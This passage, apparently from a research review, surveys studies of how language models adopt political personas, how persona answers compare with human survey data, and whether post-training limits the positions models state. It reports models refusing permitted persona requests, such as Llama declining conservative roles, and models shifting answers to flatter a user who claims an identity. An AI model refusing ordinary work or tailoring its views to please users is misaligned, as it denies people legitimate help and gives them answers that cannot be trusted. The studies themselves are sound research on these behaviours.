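When given a left-wing authoritarian persona, the models were more consistently left-wing on economics than under any other persona, but they took the authoritarian side on social propositions slightly less than half the time. The number of propositions on each axis doesn't explain this, because each figure is a share within one axis. Weighting the propositions by their effect on the score made almost no difference. In the essays Azzopardi and Moshfeghi collected, most models failed to reach this left-wing authoritarian corner.

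The authoritarian-left persona moved all seven models in the requested social direction. With no persona, the models took the authoritarian side on about 37% of social propositions, and the persona raised that share by 11 percentage points. Debevc and colleagues describe this result as a failure to move most models in the requested direction, which seems too strong given their figures. The authoritarian-right persona raised the share by about 30 points, so the word "authoritarian" had much less effect when it was paired with "left".

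Debevc and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment whether the result comes from a shortage of authoritarian-left views in the training text, the effects of safety training, or a mismatch between the questionnaire and how the models represent a left-wing authoritarian. They did find evidence against outright refusal, since an automatic search of the written-answer version found refusals in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left answers to social propositions.

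The written answers also show how a model can stay in character and still give answers that don't score as its assigned position. Gemma 3 27B, playing a left-wing authoritarian, rejected the proposition about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" on the grounds that crime has social causes. A committed communist might well say both, but the test scores both answers as libertarian. These are only examples, and the team doesn't estimate how often such reasoning occurs.

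### How the persona is worded

Debevc and colleagues used short labels for half of their persona prompts and, for the other half, descriptions of economic and social principles that ran to several sentences. In the larger models, the descriptions usually moved positions further towards the ends of the economic axis than the labels did. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, prompt length made no difference. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's use of short labels therefore probably narrowed the ranges of positions they measured, at least for the more capable models.

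Debevc and colleagues credit an earlier version of this finding to *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), but that study did not test long descriptions or political personas. The evidence on length comes from Debevc and colleagues' own work.

Lutz and colleagues compared different ways of assigning a race and gender to a persona. For example, they told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of such a woman, or gave it an interview in which she had already described herself. In some prompts, they conveyed the identity only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

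The interview format and the surnames produced fewer stereotypes in self-descriptions. On 100 survey questions, the interview format also brought the best model's answers slightly closer to those of real respondents. When the identity was stated explicitly, the distance fell from 0.14 to 0.12; random answers would score 0.25. Nobody seems to have tried the interview format with extreme political personas. It might help, because an interview could establish the character's views without an ambiguous label such as "libertarian".

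A persona can also change how much the answer format matters. For *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,240 answers to the Political Compass Test from six models, combining 20 sets of instructions with 21 persona settings that covered age, gender, nationality, class and political orientation. Political orientation had the largest effect on the scores. Gender and class also affected scores in most models, but the team detected no effect from age or nationality.

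For each persona, they compared answers chosen from a list with answers in free text:

distance = ½ × (|change in share agreeing| + |change in share disagreeing| + |change in share taking no side|)

Suppose a model agrees with a statement 80% of the time and disagrees 20% when it chooses from a list. In free text, it agrees 30% of the time, disagrees 50% and takes no side 20%. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5.

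In all six models, the distance was much smaller for left-wing personas than for others. Wright and colleagues take this as further evidence of a left-leaning default. It also fits the contrast between essays and fixed answers, since a list of options changes the answers most when the persona's views are far from what the model would otherwise write.

The free-text answers also repeated some of the same reasons across personas. Wright and colleagues grouped similar sentences and found 584 recurring justifications, which they call tropes. Among the answers on social values, 32 tropes appeared under every political orientation, from far left to far right. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits. So a persona can change how often a model takes a side without giving it a new set of reasons.

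Shared tropes are weaker evidence of a shared outlook than they may seem, because a trope counts as shared if it appears at all under each orientation, even if it is common under one and rare under another. The method also discarded about 95% of the sentences as too isolated, too generic or not justifications, and these may have included arguments specific to one persona.

### What a persona audit should vary and report

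Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that resemble real use, checking how much the results depend on the prompt, and limiting claims to the setting tested. In a persona audit, the default position needs the same checks as the positions stated in role. If a researcher measures the default with one prompt and the personas with 300, the displacement between them will include effects specific to that one prompt.

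Reordering the answers is the easiest check, and it is becoming more common. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how further training changes a model's politics, lists the options in both orders, averages the results and submits the answers to the test's own website for scoring. Averaging across both orders removes a preference for the first option but not a tendency to agree. To detect that tendency, a researcher can reverse the meaning of some propositions and see whether the answers reverse too.

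The persona text should vary at least as much as the questions, with several wordings for each ideology, both short and long. Two control personas would also help: a centrist, to show which way the model leans when its role doesn't favour a side, and a politically neutral character described at the same length, like the one Bućan and colleagues used.

Published results should report the average and spread of positions for each persona, the strength and direction of the answers on each axis, and separate counts of refusals and neutral answers. Lutz and colleagues also ask researchers to document and justify how they worded their personas, which would let others check whether the prompt is the reason no answers fall in a particular corner of the plot.

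Computing time is an obstacle when the model has to write its answers. Debevc and colleagues used about 40 GPU hours for direct scoring in 14 languages, but about 672 for written answers in English alone. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* used fixed answers partly because written ones were impractical for millions of responses. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of variations with fixed answers, then collect written answers for a sample that includes the personas and propositions where the model fell short.

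## How persona answers compare with those of real people

A model told to answer as a conservative Republican may rely on descriptions of Republicans in its training text, many of them written by people who aren't Republicans. Its answers could then differ both from its default position and from what Republicans tell pollsters. Testing only models can't reveal the second difference, so researchers also compare persona answers with survey answers from the group the persona represents.

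### ChatGPT as an average Democrat or Republican

The best-known early test, in *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), included no real respondents. ChatGPT responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test with no persona, as an average Democrat and an average Republican, and as a radical version of each. The tests were run in spring 2023 on ChatGPT 3.5, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

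The team asked every question 100 times in each condition, shuffling the order each time, and scored the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They averaged the scores for each question and fitted a straight line:

default answer to question i = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer to question i + error

| Persona | Slope, β₁ | Correlation with default answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.957 |
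| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | -0.193 | -0.118 |
| Radical Republican | -0.916 | -0.859 |

A correlation measures only whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. The radical Democrat mostly takes the same sides as the average Democrat, but more strongly, so its correlation is nearly as high. The slope shows the difference in strength. When the radical Democrat's answers to two questions are 1 point apart, the default answers are about 0.6 apart. The figures for the average Republican are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the default answers were unrelated to that persona's answers rather than opposed to them.

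As a check, the team had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions. Its default answers to these correlated strongly with those of both personas, so the party labels alone don't create the gap. The default answers also correlated strongly with those ChatGPT gave as a Lula supporter in Brazil (0.97) and as a Labour supporter in the United Kingdom (0.98).

All these figures compare ChatGPT's answers with other ChatGPT answers. Motoki and colleagues relied on earlier studies to assume that it could impersonate a Democrat or a Republican, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When they had ChatGPT answer as a member of the military, the answers resembled the Democrat persona's more than the Republican's, although polling they cite found more Republicans (34%) than Democrats (29%) among veterans and serving personnel. They count this as further evidence of bias, but it also suggests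 that some of the personas are inaccurate, which is a problem for a test that uses personas as its standard of comparison.

Even if the Democrat persona were perfectly accurate, a match between its answers and the model's default answers would show that the answers are similar, not that the model holds those beliefs. The match could come from training text, human ratings or a guess about who is asking. It could also follow from the formula, which multiplies how strongly the persona calls for an answer by the model's willingness to give it. Default answers reflect willingness alone, so if the Democrat persona adds little to that, its answers will match the default almost automatically.

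Törnberg and Schimmel later supplied the missing human benchmark by comparing the answers of six newer models with those that Democrats and Republicans had given to 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The models' default answers were also closer to those of real Democrats than to those of real Republicans on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

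When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats on 500 partisan questions fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. The models that leaned furthest left by default shifted right the most. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that those models would have been harder to move if they had a firm ideology.

### Does describing a group bring a model closer to it?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 Pew questions. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are long out of date, but later studies still use the method. For each question, the team compared the share of people choosing each option with the probability that the model gave it:

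alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

The distance is how far the answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model always chooses the first. Then 30% of the answers have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, which makes a distance of 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The model loses a third of the score even though it picks the group's most popular answer, because it never gives the answers that the other 60% chose. The team averaged this score over all the questions.

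"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested personas by describing 22 groups to the models and asking 500 contentious questions. The researchers tried three kinds of description: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever worked best, which favours the models. Most models moved modestly closer to the group described. Alignment tended to rise by a similar amount for every group, so a model that had represented some groups better than others still did.

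By default, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer option, and its answers implied 99% approval of Joe Biden. They matched the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement among them.

The base model davinci had an alignment of 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figures were 0.683 and 0.721. Text-davinci-003 "leans liberal" in the sense that it is closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it is further from both groups than davinci was. Santurkar and colleagues say they don't view models as having opinions of their own.

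### Playing German party leaders

The published positions of political parties provide another benchmark. Before German elections, the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice website, asks parties and voters to respond to the same statements with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) collected 418 of these statements from 11 elections and gave them to six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. The models answered first without a persona and then with one describing a party's leader in parliament, including the leader's name, party, gender, year of birth and education.

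When playing a party leader, every model moved toward that leader's party, but by very different amounts. With a leader from the conservative CDU-CSU, agreement with the party rose by over 24% for GPT-4o, over 12% for Command R+ and only about 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet played the leader of the right-wing AfD, their answers still agreed more with the CDU-CSU and the economically liberal FDP than with the AfD.

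Part of a model's measured agreement with a party can come from the scoring. An exact match earns 1 point, an opposite answer earns 0, and "neutral" against "agree" or "disagree" earns 0.5, so a model that always answers "neutral" gets at least 50% with every party. Claude 3 Sonnet's default agreement with the AfD was 45.8%, but it fell to 5.5% when Batzner and colleagues counted only exact matches, so the model had mostly avoided taking sides. On Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters, the most popular imitation of the AfD's Alice Weidel agreed with her party 58% of the time, which is not much higher than the score for always answering "neutral".

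Factual errors about the parties also explain some of the mismatch. When the team asked directly how a party had responded to a statement, the models were often wrong, especially about the CDU-CSU and the Social Democrats. A model may therefore follow a prompt to answer as a conservative leader and still get the party's policy wrong.

Batzner and colleagues also tried to distinguish following a role from sycophancy, or flattering the user. They compared the prompt "You are Friedrich Merz", which assigns the model a role, with "I am Friedrich Merz", which identifies the user. They expected "I am" to shift the model's default answers partially and "You are" to shift them completely. The two prompts produced almost the same answers, and traces of the default remained in both. The paper counts both predictions as confirmed, but the second clearly failed. They conclude that "sycophancy" is the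 wrong word and that "persona-based steerability" describes the behaviour without implying a motive.

The more neutral term is sensible, but similar answers don't prove a common cause. The "I am" prompt introduces a politician and then requires a series of answers without asking for the model's own opinion, so a model could reasonably interpret it as a request for the politician's views. The conservative asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did ask for the model's own view, so the shift to the right there is much harder to explain as role-play.

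### Too typical and too much alike

Simulated conservatives tend to disagree with one another less than real conservatives do. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) described each of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies to ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and collected 30 simulated sets of answers per person. The answers were ratings, from 0 to 100, of how warmly the person felt toward groups such as Republicans, Muslims or immigrants.

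Every overall simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one, although that is a lenient standard when people's answers vary widely. For particular groups of respondents, the simulated averages for feelings about liberals, conservatives and the two parties were often 10 to 20 points off, usually showing too much hostility. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

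The simulated answers also varied too little, which can mislead anyone who uses them to plan a survey. A researcher using the simulated data would calculate that 33 people are enough to detect a rise in partisan hostility since 2012 with 99% power. With the human data, the researcher would need almost ten times as many. The team also estimated how traits such as age and education relate to these feelings. The simulated and human data gave significantly different results for 48% of the estimates, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

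Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), tested four models in studies with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups. They found that models misrepresent these groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. They add that prompting a model with an identity can imply that the identity determines what a person thinks.

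*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received a description of each person that included personal values.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the persona, as a share of all human variation | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
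| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Independent patterns in the answers (participation ratio) | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

Among real people, the persona description accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers. In the models, it produces 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation as it does in people. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Two retired teachers with the same values and income may disagree about immigration, but a model answering as each of them tends to give the answer typical of their shared profile both times.

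The correlations with individuals are low partly because the profiles leave out most of what makes people differ. Always giving the exact typical answer for each profile would produce a correlation of only about 0.44, and the models reach roughly 60% of that. Repeating the question doesn't recover the missing variety, since the differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the human variation that the profiles leave unexplained.

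The models also relied heavily on a few details. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third for people. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

Persona answers sometimes understate the differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. The polling firm Verasight reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that its simulated respondents were off by 6.6 percentage points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model pulled every group toward an even split. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 barely reduced the error. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but Bisbee and colleagues also found larger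 errors within parties.

### The case for simulated respondents

Defenders mostly argue that simulated respondents can be useful without matching individuals. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) recounts that the study by Argyle and colleagues that started this line of work found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real answers. In market research, Maier and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, and found that a model ranked the products by appeal about 90% as reliably as people do when asked twice. They had the model answer in free text and then matched the text to points on a scale, which kept the spread of answers realistic.

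*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) objects that a model that can predict one missing answer from a real person's other answers may still be unable to invent a believable respondent. When models filled in the whole election questionnaire that Argyle and colleagues had used, a simple classifier could tell the models' answers from human ones more than 99% of the time.

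A more modest defence of simulated surveys is that they can be combined with human data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that about 100 human responses, roughly 1% of a full survey, are enough to reduce the bias in simulated estimates to 5% or less. It works best to use most of those responses to correct the estimates rather than to train the model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tries to make the simulated people more varied, but cautions against using them in place of real surveys.

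Suchecki and Florès think both camps are describing the same behaviour. If a model gives the typical answer for each profile, its comparisons between broad groups will often be accurate even though its answers for individuals are wrong. They would use simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire or compare large segments of a population, but not to study differences within a segment.

### What a match or a miss says about the model

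A persona that accurately matches real people's answers is evidence that the model knows how those people answer. If a model reproduced the survey answers of both Democrats and Republicans, the two sets would contradict each other, and the model could hardly hold both. The match would not show which set, if either, reflected the model's own views.

Inaccuracy is more informative, but only if the errors form the right pattern. Here are some invented averages on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right):

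| | Real answers | Caricature | Pull to the middle | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Republicans | 70 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

Every simulated figure is off by 10 points, so reporting only the size of the error would make the three cases look identical. The caricature exaggerates the difference between the parties, as in the data from Bisbee and colleagues. The pull to the middle resembles Verasight's result and could come from cautious answering. Neither error favours one side. In the last column, both personas are too far left by the same amount, which suggests that the model has the same tendency across roles, as expected under the resistance reading.

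Suchecki and Florès find that each model shifts its answers by its own amount, whatever the persona. But their questions also cover subjects such as trust and well-being, and a tendency to choose high numbers could produce this shift without any political leaning. Even a clearly political shift could come from the Assistant rather than from a hidden view.

Extreme personas are the hardest to check because none of these surveys provides a benchmark for the corners of the Political Compass Test. The models that Debevc and colleagues tested fell well short of the authoritarian-left corner, but real people on the authoritarian left might too. Checking this would require giving the same test to several hundred such people.

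## Whether training limits the positions a model will state

Models given left-wing authoritarian or right-wing libertarian personas often give answers that fall well short of those corners of the political compass. Developers may have trained the models not to state such extreme positions. But a model can also fall short for reasons unrelated to any policy, and some of these would remain even if its developer dropped every rule about content.

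### Four reasons a persona can fall short

Suppose a model with a left-wing authoritarian persona is asked whether it agrees that the state should be able to close newspapers. "Strongly agree" would fit the persona, but the model gives another answer.

Post-training rewards a model for declining certain requests, and a request to state a position may resemble them closely enough that the model declines or covers both sides.

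The limit could also come from a trained disposition, such as the Assistant's mildness, that carries over into the role. The model plays the role but softens the character's views. An authoritarian character, for example, might want an independent review board to approve the closing of any newspaper.

A small model may simply know too little about the ideology to work out what its supporters think about the press.

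Or, as Azzopardi and Moshfeghi suspected, the model may have learned to bundle positions together. Pre-training alone could cause this, since in much American writing, people who want higher taxes on the rich also defend civil liberties. The word "left" may then pull the social answers towards the libertarian end, even with "authoritarian" next to it.

Three tests would help to tell these causes apart:

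| Cause | Model says which answer such a person would give | Prompt states the persona's view on the proposition | Same model before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Correct | Still declines | Does not decline |
| Leaking disposition | Correct | Complies mildly, and leans the same way in other roles | Falls less short |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong or vague | Takes the side, with thin arguments | Falls just as short |
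| Bundled associations | Wrong mainly for unusual combinations | Improves, though the label may still win | Falls just as short |

Nobody seems to have run all three on extreme political personas, but several studies come close to one or another of them.

### Personas with unusual combinations of views

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common in the Pew data they used, where 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

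The team paired each of 60 stances on politics, race and gender with a group that tends to hold it, with the opposite group, and with no group. Seven models wrote 105,000 statements in these roles, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. The table shows the share of statements that supported the requested side.

| Persona | Politics | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alone | 91.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
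| Stance with a group that tends to hold it | 92.5% | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Stance with the opposite group | 75.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

The average gap between the last two rows is 9.7 percentage points, but on politics it is nearly 17. Refusal and missing knowledge can't explain much of that, because the same models argued for the same political stances more than 90% of the time when the prompt named no group. The clearest case is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took the requested side 100% of the time when the prompt gave only the stance, but 83.5% of the time when the prompt stated the stance and added a political label that didn't fit it.

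Further training can reveal the same links between positions on different topics. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), researchers trained Llama-2-7B on partisan answers about a single topic. After left-wing training on guns, 97% of its answers about the economy were left-wing and fewer than 1% were right-wing. After right-wing training on guns, 28% were left-wing and 55% were right-wing. The link between guns and economics presumably came from what the model had learned earlier. Guns were less strongly linked to some other topics. After the right-wing gun training, only 18% of the answers about gender were right-wing.

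Bundling is also a good explanation for the missing corners. Debevc and colleagues' results for their four corner personas allow a rough check. On social propositions, changing "left" to "right" in a libertarian persona lowered the share of answers on the requested side by 16 points, and changing "right" to "left" in an authoritarian persona lowered it by 19.

Bundling explains why "authoritarian" works so much better when paired with "right" than with "left", and why the libertarian right persona is weak. A libertarian disposition that affected every role could not explain this, because both authoritarian personas would then fall short by about the same amount. There is some sign of such a disposition, since the two libertarian personas average 71% and the two authoritarian ones about 58%. Part of the authoritarian-left shortfall may also come from the questionnaire, which scores some orthodox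 communist answers as libertarian.

If bundling is the main cause, fuller descriptions should help, because they leave less for the model to fill in by association. The follow-up by Bućan and colleagues is consistent with this. Four of its seven commercial models reached all four quadrants when given full-length personas, so they evidently had the knowledge needed to state those positions and would do so. The other three stayed near the middle under every corner persona. Bundling doesn't explain that, because those models should still have reached the two conventional corners.

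### Models before and after post-training

Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 2 trained in different ways. Those trained only to imitate example replies took the requested side 81.1% of the time. The rate was 87.8% for versions trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and 90.3% for those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The versions trained on human preferences thus followed personas better, though those trained by reinforcement learning improved most on stances associated with liberals and women.

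Models that took the requested side more reliably produced less varied statements. The team measured how far apart in meaning the statements for a single persona were, with higher scores for more varied statements. Models trained on examples alone scored 0.52 to 0.54, and those trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.35 to 0.42. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took the requested side most reliably, scored only 0.19. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because different developers used different data, and it includes no base model.

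*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their post-trained versions. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers gave each model a description of the task and some examples, such as a survey respondent's earlier answers, and had it predict the next answer. Accuracy was significantly lower after post-training in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in only 7. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

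Accuracy understates the change. For respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, Gemma's accuracy only slipped from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the team also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the person's real answer:

typical probability of the real answer = e^(−loss)

Gemma's loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 after post-training, so the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. It still guessed right nearly as often, but when it guessed wrong, it assigned almost no probability to the correct answer.

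These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who gave models a different task. Their prompts stated the view to argue for, whereas the models in *Spectrum Tuning* had to infer a person's views from examples. Post-training seems to make models better at arguing for a stated view but worse at inferring views from examples. Prompting with a short label such as "left-wing authoritarian" falls between these tasks, since the label names the ideology but leaves the model to infer a position on each of 62 propositions.

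In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) directly tested what happens when training favours one side, which neither of the studies above shows. They used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six values, for 12 training runs per model, and tested the copies at intervals during training.

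The models' defaults changed first, and very early in training they chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. Their ability to take the other side when instructed also declined, though more slowly, including on topics that the training had left out. By the end, the Llama copies chose the favoured action almost regardless of which side the prompt asked for.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen without any rule against the other side. In its standard form, the ideal result of training is

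new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is larger when training lets the model move further from where it started. If one side always earns Δ more reward than the other, training multiplies the odds in that side's favour by e^(βΔ). If the odds start even and Δ is 1, they become about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1 and about 148 to 1 when β is 5.

A persona might multiply the odds of the opposite answer by 18, as in the earlier newspaper example. If the effect of training carries over to prompts with a persona, the model gives the persona's answer far more often in the first case. In the second, it still gives the favoured answer about eight times as often as the persona's answer, even though its developer may only have wanted a consistent default.

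That calculation depends on the model still understanding the persona. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing one side of a value and asking models which of the two actions expressed it. Performance on this task fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions, and when a model failed a question on one test, it usually failed it on the other too. Cases where a model recognised the right action but didn't choose it made up only a small share.

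Much of the knowledge that appears to be missing must still be there. A little further training on the recognition questions alone raised both abilities in Llama from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its new default. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing action from a list could still argue for it in their own words. They seem more likely to have learned a habit of picking one kind of action whatever the question than to have lost the knowledge. Dierking and colleagues note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery, and they don't claim that one loss causes the other.

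The experiment is not meant to describe commercial models, whose training mixes many aims. Personas produce large shifts in the positions that recent commercial models state, which suggests that ordinary post-training is much less one-sided. Still, the experiment shows that a limit on personas can be a side effect of training the default, and that a multiple-choice test can fail to detect a model's knowledge of an ideology.

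### Refusals that may come from missing knowledge

Models sometimes refuse requests for reasons other than a safety rule. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless requests and requests beyond a model's abilities. The wording also varies, with some refusals citing a policy and others asking for missing context or changing the subject.

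Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, argue that models refuse some political requests because they lack the ability to answer them. They gave 126 political statements to two models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They prompted each model to respond with no role, as a liberal and as a conservative, sometimes after reading arguments for or against the statement. When prompted to respond as a conservative, Llama often refused, mostly on socially disputed topics, while Gemma usually answered.

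The team then examined both models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Over the 126 statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. Gemma averaged 7.3 times as many active features per statement as Llama. Its features also tended to concern political subjects such as policy criticism, while many of Llama's concerned syntax or procedure.

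Kabir and colleagues call the combination of reliable persona-following and rich political features "ideological depth". On their account, a shallow model given a conservative persona refuses because it lacks the concepts to play it. As evidence, they report that Gemma refused more often across topics after they switched off a small set of its political features.

That experiment is the best evidence in the study because it produced refusals without adding any safety rule. It shows that missing political features can cause refusals, but it is much less certain that they cause Llama's. Different teams built the autoencoders used to count features, and Llama's was trained on the base model rather than the chat model under test, so part of the gap in feature counts may come from the autoencoders.

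Llama also seems able to state right-wing positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that Llama 3.1 8B moved in the requested direction when given a right-authoritarian label, in tests where the software allowed no refusals. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) found that changing Llama's internal activity along a single partisan direction reliably reversed its stances and made it mention politicians and institutions that suited the new side. A model without the relevant concepts would be unlikely to do this. But when Kabir and colleagues tried something similar, they mostly got more refusals. The probability of a liberal answer fell only from 96% to 80% in Llama, but it fell from nearly 100% to 45% in Gemma. The two studies may have found different directions inside the same model.

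*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) claims that refusals learned in safety training conceal unfair preferences between social groups that models still have. The evidence comes from models whose internal activity the researchers had changed, and the change may have created the preferences it seemed to uncover. The researchers raise this worry themselves and report that scores on an established bias test stayed largely stable after the change, which makes a general distortion less likely. But where the original model gave no answer, the new answer can't be compared with an earlier one. Also, a model that has to pick one group from a list will pick one even if it had no preference.

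### Playing immoral characters

Fiction allows a test of the leaking disposition, because a villain's part is easy to understand and clashes with nearly everything the Assistant's training rewards. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models continue scenes from novels as one of 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model then looked for places where the portrayal departed from the character's description and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

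score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of ratings) − 0.1 × (worst rating) + 0.15 × (number of speeches)

A portrayal with two lapses, rated 3 and 2, over four speeches would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. These are the average results:

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

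The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, or roughly one extra point of severity per portrayal. Most of the drop occurs between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because safety rules give a model no reason to refuse to play a selfish person. Rarity doesn't explain the drop either, because egoists make up 27.5% of the characters in the full collection and paragons 23.6%. A better explanation is that the model's helpful disposition carries over into the role. The simulated stories of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the model was more cautious than the persona where the two diverged.

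In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and threaten each other, and one of them gave away a valuable secret. Its villains were aggressive but not deceitful. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression.

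"Too Good to be Bad" attributes the whole decline in role-play scores for villains to safety training, but this is an inference, because the study tested only finished models. Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Negative traits had a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), yet "loyal" had a higher penalty than "cruel" or "manipulative", and developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. The comparison between developers is also mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 lower on villains than on flawed-but-good characters, compared with 0.52 for the average model, which fits Anthropic's reputation for strict safety training, but Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score. A schemer may also be harder to write than an honest person, because the text has to hide a motive and hint at it at the same time. Having base models write the same scenes would help show how much of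 the decline comes from safety training.

Models have less trouble playing toxic characters when answering questionnaires. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, and the characters consistently scored low on care and fairness. The difference resembles the one between essays and fixed answers in the political studies.

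*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes a method that makes models portray immoral characters more faithfully, and warns that this increases the risk of misuse.

### What developers say they intend

A developer can limit what a model says by default, what a user can get it to say, or both. OpenAI's published rules treat the two differently. They appear in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the version of February 2025. (OpenAI has revised the document since, and Dierking and colleagues cite a version from August 2026.)

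By default, models should "assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, so a user's instructions can override them. Under other rules, models should not help with the targeted manipulation of political views, extremist agendas that promote violence, or hateful content about protected groups. It seems that a model could therefore write an essay in favour of one-party rule and a planned economy, but not messages designed to manipulate a particular group of voters.

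OpenAI says it wants models to follow applicable instructions from the company, developers and users even when some people might disagree with the result, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), similarly argues that a model too heavily trained towards one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them, but it accepts that developers may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech.

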